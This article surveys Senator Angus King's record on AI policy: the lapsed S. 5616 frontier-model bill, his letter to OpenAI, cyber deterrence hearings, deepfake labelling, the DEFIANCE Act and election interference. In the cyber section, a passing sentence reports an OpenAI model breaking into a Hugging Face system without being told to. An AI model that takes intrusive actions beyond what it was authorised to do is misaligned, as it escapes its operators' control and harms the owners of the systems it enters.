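Senators who want stricter rules raise a more damaging objection. In the same month, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for federal standards with "independent testing". A test run by the developer is not independent. Companies have a strong motive to test leniently, and weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe.

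### The end of the bill

The Senate referred S. 5616 to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Romney introduced it. King was not a member of that committee, although FedScoop reported that all five sponsors were. The bill lapsed without a vote when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after its introduction. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day.

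The sponsors must have expected this. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged at once that the bill had come too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025. Romney had hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration.

Apparently nobody reintroduced the December 2024 bill. The bills senators were discussing by September 2026 had other authors. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Department of Energy to test advanced AI for risks that explicitly included loss of control. John Thune, the majority leader, was preparing a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that Thune's bill was the only one with a chance before 2027.

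Part of the 2024 idea reached federal policy in a weaker form. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes Executive Order 14409 as setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. S. 5616 would have required developers to submit their results and allowed officials to stop the release.

### King on AI companies and federal rules

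King had also put pressure on a developer directly. In July 2024, between the framework and the bill, he and four colleagues led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company illegally stopped employees from warning regulators about the risks of its technology.

Tomic (2024), in *Angus King Signs Onto Letter Probing OpenAI Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce the alleged restrictive agreements and to explain how employees could raise concerns. They also asked how it protected its models from theft, a question close to King's cybersecurity work, and whether it would commit to letting federal agencies test its next model before release. OpenAI told The Hill that it took safety very seriously and would keep working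 with policymakers, but its reply did not commit it to any of the senators' requests.

The letter went further in two respects than S. 5616, the bill King cosponsored five months later. The bill did not provide for government testers to examine a model themselves, and it had no protections for whistleblowers. It may have been easier to ask for more in the letter because a letter from five senators cannot compel a company to do anything.

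The next dispute was over a provision in Republicans' 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In a letter publicised by Maine House Democrats, 39 Maine legislators urged Susan Collins, the state's Republican senator, to reject it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with King in the majority and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. King's vote is consistent with S. 5616, which had no clause overriding state law, though such a lopsided vote is weak evidence of any one senator's views. The main House proposal of 2026, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws on AI development for three years.

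King's clearest recorded remarks about AI models in 2026 concern his own use of them. That April, while questioning Energy Secretary Chris Wright about cancelled renewable projects, he took out his phone and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for figures on wind and solar capacity. "I use it all the time," he said afterwards, according to *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026). He found it very useful for data but warned that its analysis needed care. His remarks show that he has some first-hand knowledge of the technology at 82, but they don't indicate how he would regulate it.

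King was much less visible when AI safety became a major political issue that autumn. In September, an AI researcher's resignation and warnings from company leaders led Schumer to demand a classified briefing for all senators. In *How Susan Collins and other Maine politicians are responding*, Kail (2026) reported that Collins had called for more federal oversight and that her Democratic challenger had gone further, treating AI as a matter of worker protection. *Press Releases*, from Senator Angus King's office, lists 20 announcements between 29 September and 20 November, on subjects from shipbuilding to vaccines, none about AI. Press releases are an incomplete record, especially for a member of the Intelligence Committee, who does part of his work in closed session. Still, a senator who wanted to lead on the issue would probably have issued one about AI.

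Other members of his caucus did speak up. In late November Schatz, who had led the OpenAI letter, said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quoted him alongside Mark Kelly, Chris Van Hollen and Bernie Sanders, who wanted to pause advanced AI development altogether.

King will have more influence in the next Congress because the Democrats, with whom he caucuses, won the majority in November 2026. He has backed Schumer to lead the majority, and his term runs until January 2031. According to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), Senate Democrats were already debating how to set AI guardrails quickly, and one senator had proposed a select committee to do it. King's Solarium Commission asked for dedicated cybersecurity committees in 2020 but did not get them.

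## King on AI in cyberattacks, deepfakes and elections

King's 2024 proposals counted AI-assisted hacking among the extreme risks. But in the open cyber hearings of 2025 and early 2026, he talked about deterring foreign governments and left AI to other senators. He has said much more about the use of AI to fake video. He wants the public to know where a recording comes from, but he doesn't want the government to rule on whether it is true.

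### Cyberattacks and deterrence

On 25 March 2025 the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on AI in cyber operations. King does not sit on the subcommittee, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) lists only the subcommittee's two leaders, Mike Rounds and Jacky Rosen, as present. One witness, Jim Mitre of RAND, raised a possibility that bears on King's main argument about cyber policy. He said a future AI might be so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own.

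King attended the subcommittee's 9 April hearing on Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. Before he arrived, Rounds asked about AI, and Lieutenant General William Hartman, the acting commander, explained that his force was building language models into its offensive tools and into the kits its teams use to hunt for intruders. King did not take up the subject. He complained instead that "we have no deterrent" in cyberspace, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). His examples ranged from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

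King told Hartman that a deterrent needs capacity, the will to use it, and an adversary who knows about both. He thought the United States had only the capacity. He illustrated the third condition with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine deters nobody because its owners have kept it secret. He wanted a declared doctrine under which attackers would face consequences, though not necessarily in cyberspace. This partly addresses Mitre's scenario, since a country that has lost its cyber weapons could still use sanctions or conventional force.

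Hartman agreed that the country should get better at deterring attacks, but said adversaries would always carry on some kinds of activity. He wanted to focus on deterring operations that do serious damage to national security. This is a better reply than King allowed, because Salt Typhoon was mainly espionage, which governments everywhere practise and rarely deter. King also went too far in saying that the country had never responded to the Sony attack. President Obama imposed sanctions on North Korea over it in January 2015, and the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon in January 2025. King has a stronger case if he means that no response has hurt the attackers enough to make them stop.

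On 15 January 2026, King raised the same idea at the Armed Services Committee with Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, President Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency. King asked whether the country should have "a publicly declared deterrent policy in cyberspace". Rudd answered that he didn't know it was his role to have an opinion on that, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *Military Nominee Cannot Answer Senator King Question* (2026). Rudd offered to develop options that political leaders could then declare or not.

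Two weeks later, at the Intelligence Committee, King asked Rudd the milder question of whether it would be important to have a deterrence strategy that adversaries knew about. "The short answer is yes; I do," Rudd replied. King's office correctly announced this as an agreement, but a government can warn an adversary privately, so Rudd still had not endorsed the public declaration King had asked about on 15 January. The announcement's headline also wrongly called Rudd the nominee for National Security Advisor. King did not mention AI in either of the exchanges his office published.

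Rudd, by then in office, appeared before the full Armed Services Committee on 28 April. King asked nothing in the open session, though the committee had also met behind closed doors that day. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that AI was speeding up every stage of an attack and that a purely defensive posture was no longer enough. She promised to "impose consequences" on attackers. That is closer to what King wants, but an adversary couldn't tell from her promise which attacks would bring a response.

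King had told Hartman that "you can't patch your way out of this", and AI has since strengthened his case. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. In November 2026 Rounds and Maria Cantwell warned the Director of National Intelligence that AI was helping attackers exploit flaws faster than many organisations could respond. In a letter quoted in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026), they wrote that installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months.

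But the same models also help defenders. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the April hearing that Microsoft, one of the companies with early access to Mythos, had just announced about 270 patches in a week, though she was only assuming Mythos had found the flaws.

AI makes deterrence harder. Sutton said the technology had made advanced attacks easier and blurred the line between governments and other attackers. The United States can threaten the Kremlin, but it has much less leverage over an anonymous criminal who now has similar tools. It also cannot deter a model that breaks into a system without being told to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. CSIS considers fears of autonomous attacks misplaced and thinks the urgent problem is that AI makes familiar methods faster. On that view, ordinary defences matter more than King's deterrence doctrine.

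King looked up energy figures on Claude during one of his hearings that April. Bobic and Larreal reported that he also uses the chatbot to prepare for hearings, though he remains wary of its analysis.

### Labelling fakes and authenticating real footage

King was worried about deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI) well before generative AI became a consumer product. In 2018 he described how easily someone could invent a video of him speaking, and called this "pretty damn unsettling" for a person in his line of work. In January 2019 he raised the danger with the heads of the intelligence agencies. He asked them to tell the public whenever they knew a foreign group was trying to influence an election, according to Leary's Maine Public report, *King*. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said officials would first have to be sure of their intelligence, but agreed that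 they needed to adapt as the technology changed.

King set out his position on AI content most fully on 7 September 2023, when he questioned Rick Stevens, the Argonne scientist, at the Energy Committee. "I don't want the government deciding what is true and not true," he said (Office of Senator Angus King, *With Increasing Misinformation Online, King Suggests that Americans Need Clear Labeling*, 2023). But he thought people had a right to know that a film or article came from AI, and he asked how close the labeling technology was. Stevens replied that researchers already knew how to label such content, and that the hard part was getting companies to agree on a common method and then enforcing it.

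King then asked whether Congress could require platforms to label AI content. Stevens called that approach flawed because there would eventually be hundreds or thousands of AI generators, many of them open models from countries beyond the reach of American law. A Russian or Chinese operator could produce any amount of unmarked material, which might pass as real. Stevens concluded that society would instead have to authenticate real content by tracing it to its source.

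The two methods fail in different ways. Suppose 1,000 videos circulate before an election, 200 of them are AI fakes, and honest companies label 180 of the fakes. Someone who trusts every unlabelled video will be right about 800 of the remaining 820, but the 20 errors are likely to include the most harmful fakes, since propagandists have the strongest reason to avoid labels. Widespread labelling may also make those 20 more convincing, because viewers get used to treating unlabelled videos as real.

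Now suppose that nobody labels fakes, but 80 of the 800 real videos carry proof of where they came from. Viewers can rely on those 80, but if they distrust the other 920, they will also reject 720 real videos, such as a bystander's recording from an old phone. A politician caught on one of those 720 could dismiss it as a fake. Stevens acknowledged that even perfect authentication wouldn't show that what a speaker says is true, but King had asked only about the source.

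Experience since then supports Stevens's doubts about labels and adds a problem he did not mention, which is that platforms may not pass on the labels developers attach. Tools for removing the visible watermark from videos made with OpenAI's Sora spread online within about a week of the app's release in autumn 2025. That October, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, a tamper-evident record of its origin, but only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

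King's question was therefore more relevant than Stevens's answer suggests. Stevens talked about who makes AI content, but King had asked about the platforms that show it. Congress can't make a Russian developer add a watermark, but it can require platforms operating in the United States to display existing watermarks, though this wouldn't identify fakes that have none.

Authentication can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its image-authentication service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that had no valid proof of origin. Such failures are probably rarer than missing labels, but each one can do more harm because a false certificate makes a fake more believable.

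At an Intelligence Committee hearing in September 2023, King asked Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist, what was technically feasible in watermarking. King was already promoting his own watermark provision in the defence bill for fiscal year 2024. At the top of one announcement, his office said the provision would "require both the private and public sector" to develop effective watermarks, but at the bottom it said the provision would evaluate technology for detecting and watermarking AI content.

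The second description is the accurate one. Section 1543 of the act that President Biden signed in December 2023 directed the Defense Department to run a prize competition to evaluate such technology. Private companies could enter, but the section did not require any AI developer or platform to mark anything. In July 2024, King's office used only the narrower wording.

The office also conflated watermarking with detection. It defined a watermark as a small icon or caption that companies add when they detect altered content. But a generator's watermark is a signal the developer puts into the content as the model makes it, so nobody has to guess later. A platform that relies on detection will miss some fakes and wrongly flag some real footage.

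### The DEFIANCE Act

King supported the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue those who make or knowingly share sexually explicit deepfakes of them without consent. A label does little to help victims, who usually suffer whether or not people believe the deepfake is real. *King Bill Fighting Online “Deep Fakes” Passes Senate Unanimously* (2024), from King's office, put the damages at up to $150,000. Despite the title, Dick Durbin of Illinois was the lead sponsor, and King was one of several cosponsors from both parties.

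King's office cited a 2019 study that found 96 percent of deepfake videos were non-consensual pornography. The figure is old, but it indicates that politicians were never the main victims. The announcement also repeated the 2024 framework's warning that terrorists and foreign adversaries could misuse frontier AI, a danger the DEFIANCE Act does not address.

The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 23 July 2024. King urged the House to follow quickly, but it did not vote before that Congress ended. Durbin and his colleagues reintroduced the bill in 2025. After users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women, the Senate passed the bill unanimously again on 13 January 2026 and sent it back to the House.

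A right to sue helps most when the victim can identify the person responsible and that person has money, so it helps little against an anonymous user abroad. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, fills some of that gap by making it a crime to publish such images and requiring platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Foreign interference in elections

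King applied his rule about sources to elections at an Intelligence Committee hearing on 15 May 2024. (The first page of the printed transcript, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2025), gives the date as Tuesday 23 February, which was a Friday. The cover and King's own announcement have the right date.)

Marco Rubio, the committee's senior Republican, had asked who would tell voters the truth if a convincing fake video of a candidate appeared 72 hours before an election. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, said she could, but that a state or local official might be better placed in some cases. An interagency process called the notification framework would decide who should do it.

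King objected to the premise, saying, "I don't want the U.S. government to be the truth police." He said checking political advertising could occupy a thousand people around the clock. He wanted the agencies to disclose when a message came from a foreign source, whether or not it was true, and let voters judge it. He compared this to a Maine town meeting, where people weigh who is speaking as well as what they say, and nobody may speak with a bag over their head.

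He also wanted disclosure to be immediate and called the notification framework "a bureaucratic nightmare". Haines said officials could now complete an expedited decision within 48 hours, and King replied that this should be the standard. A 48-hour decision would leave voters one day with the warning in Rubio's scenario, and many would already have voted early.

King's rule keeps officials out of most political arguments, but it doesn't work when they can't trace a video or when an American made it. An American political consultant, for example, commissioned the calls that New Hampshire voters received in early 2024, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The rule is also hard to separate from judgments about truth. On the morning of the hearing, the CIA had disowned a fake video about a supposed CIA-backed troll farm, and Haines told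 the senators that the video's claim was "patently false". Saying only that it came from Russia would have been much less helpful.

The agencies came close to King's standard that October. A video appeared to show someone destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. About a day after it spread, three federal agencies announced that the scene was false and that Russian operatives had made the video.

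King's most dramatic warning at the May hearing did not concern AI. He said that Russian hackers had got into the election systems of "something like 35" states in 2016 and, he believed, 2018, and might still be there as "sleeper cells". He gave the example of a voter in Miami who arrives at the polls and finds her name gone from the list. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King Warns of Potential “Chaos” From Foreign Interference in American Elections* (2024) rightly replaced his figure with "[some]". The Intelligence Committee's investigation had found that Russia probed systems widely in 2016 but gained access in only a small number of states. Jen Easterly, who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, answered that the machines that record and count votes were not connected to the internet, unlike voter registration systems. Her answer is reassuring about the vote count,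 but it does not resolve King's example, which involved the registration list.

AI mattered less in the 2024 elections than many senators had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the American result, although they lacked the data to rule it out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political uses of AI in elections worldwide that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. These findings cover the tools of 2024, so they are weak evidence of what today's better and cheaper video generators can do.

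Campaigns have adopted the technology openly. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his old tweets aloud. Bobic and Larreal reported that the video carried a small "AI-generated" notice in the corner. Like the fakes King described in 2019, it appears to show a candidate giving a speech he never gave, but it meets King's demand for a label. His demand that agencies expose foreign sources doesn't apply, because the makers were American and said so.

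King's approach to foreign interference depends on agencies that look for it and are willing to announce it. At the April 2025 Cyber Command hearing he protested cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, including the reported closure of the office that shared threat information with state election officials. He called this unilateral disarmament. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 made AI a major theme but left out disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). A month later Senator Mazie Hirono asked Rudd whether Cyber Command and the National Security Agency had set up their usual joint election security group for the midterms. Rudd thought it reasonable to expect foreign interference but did not yet know of any such group.
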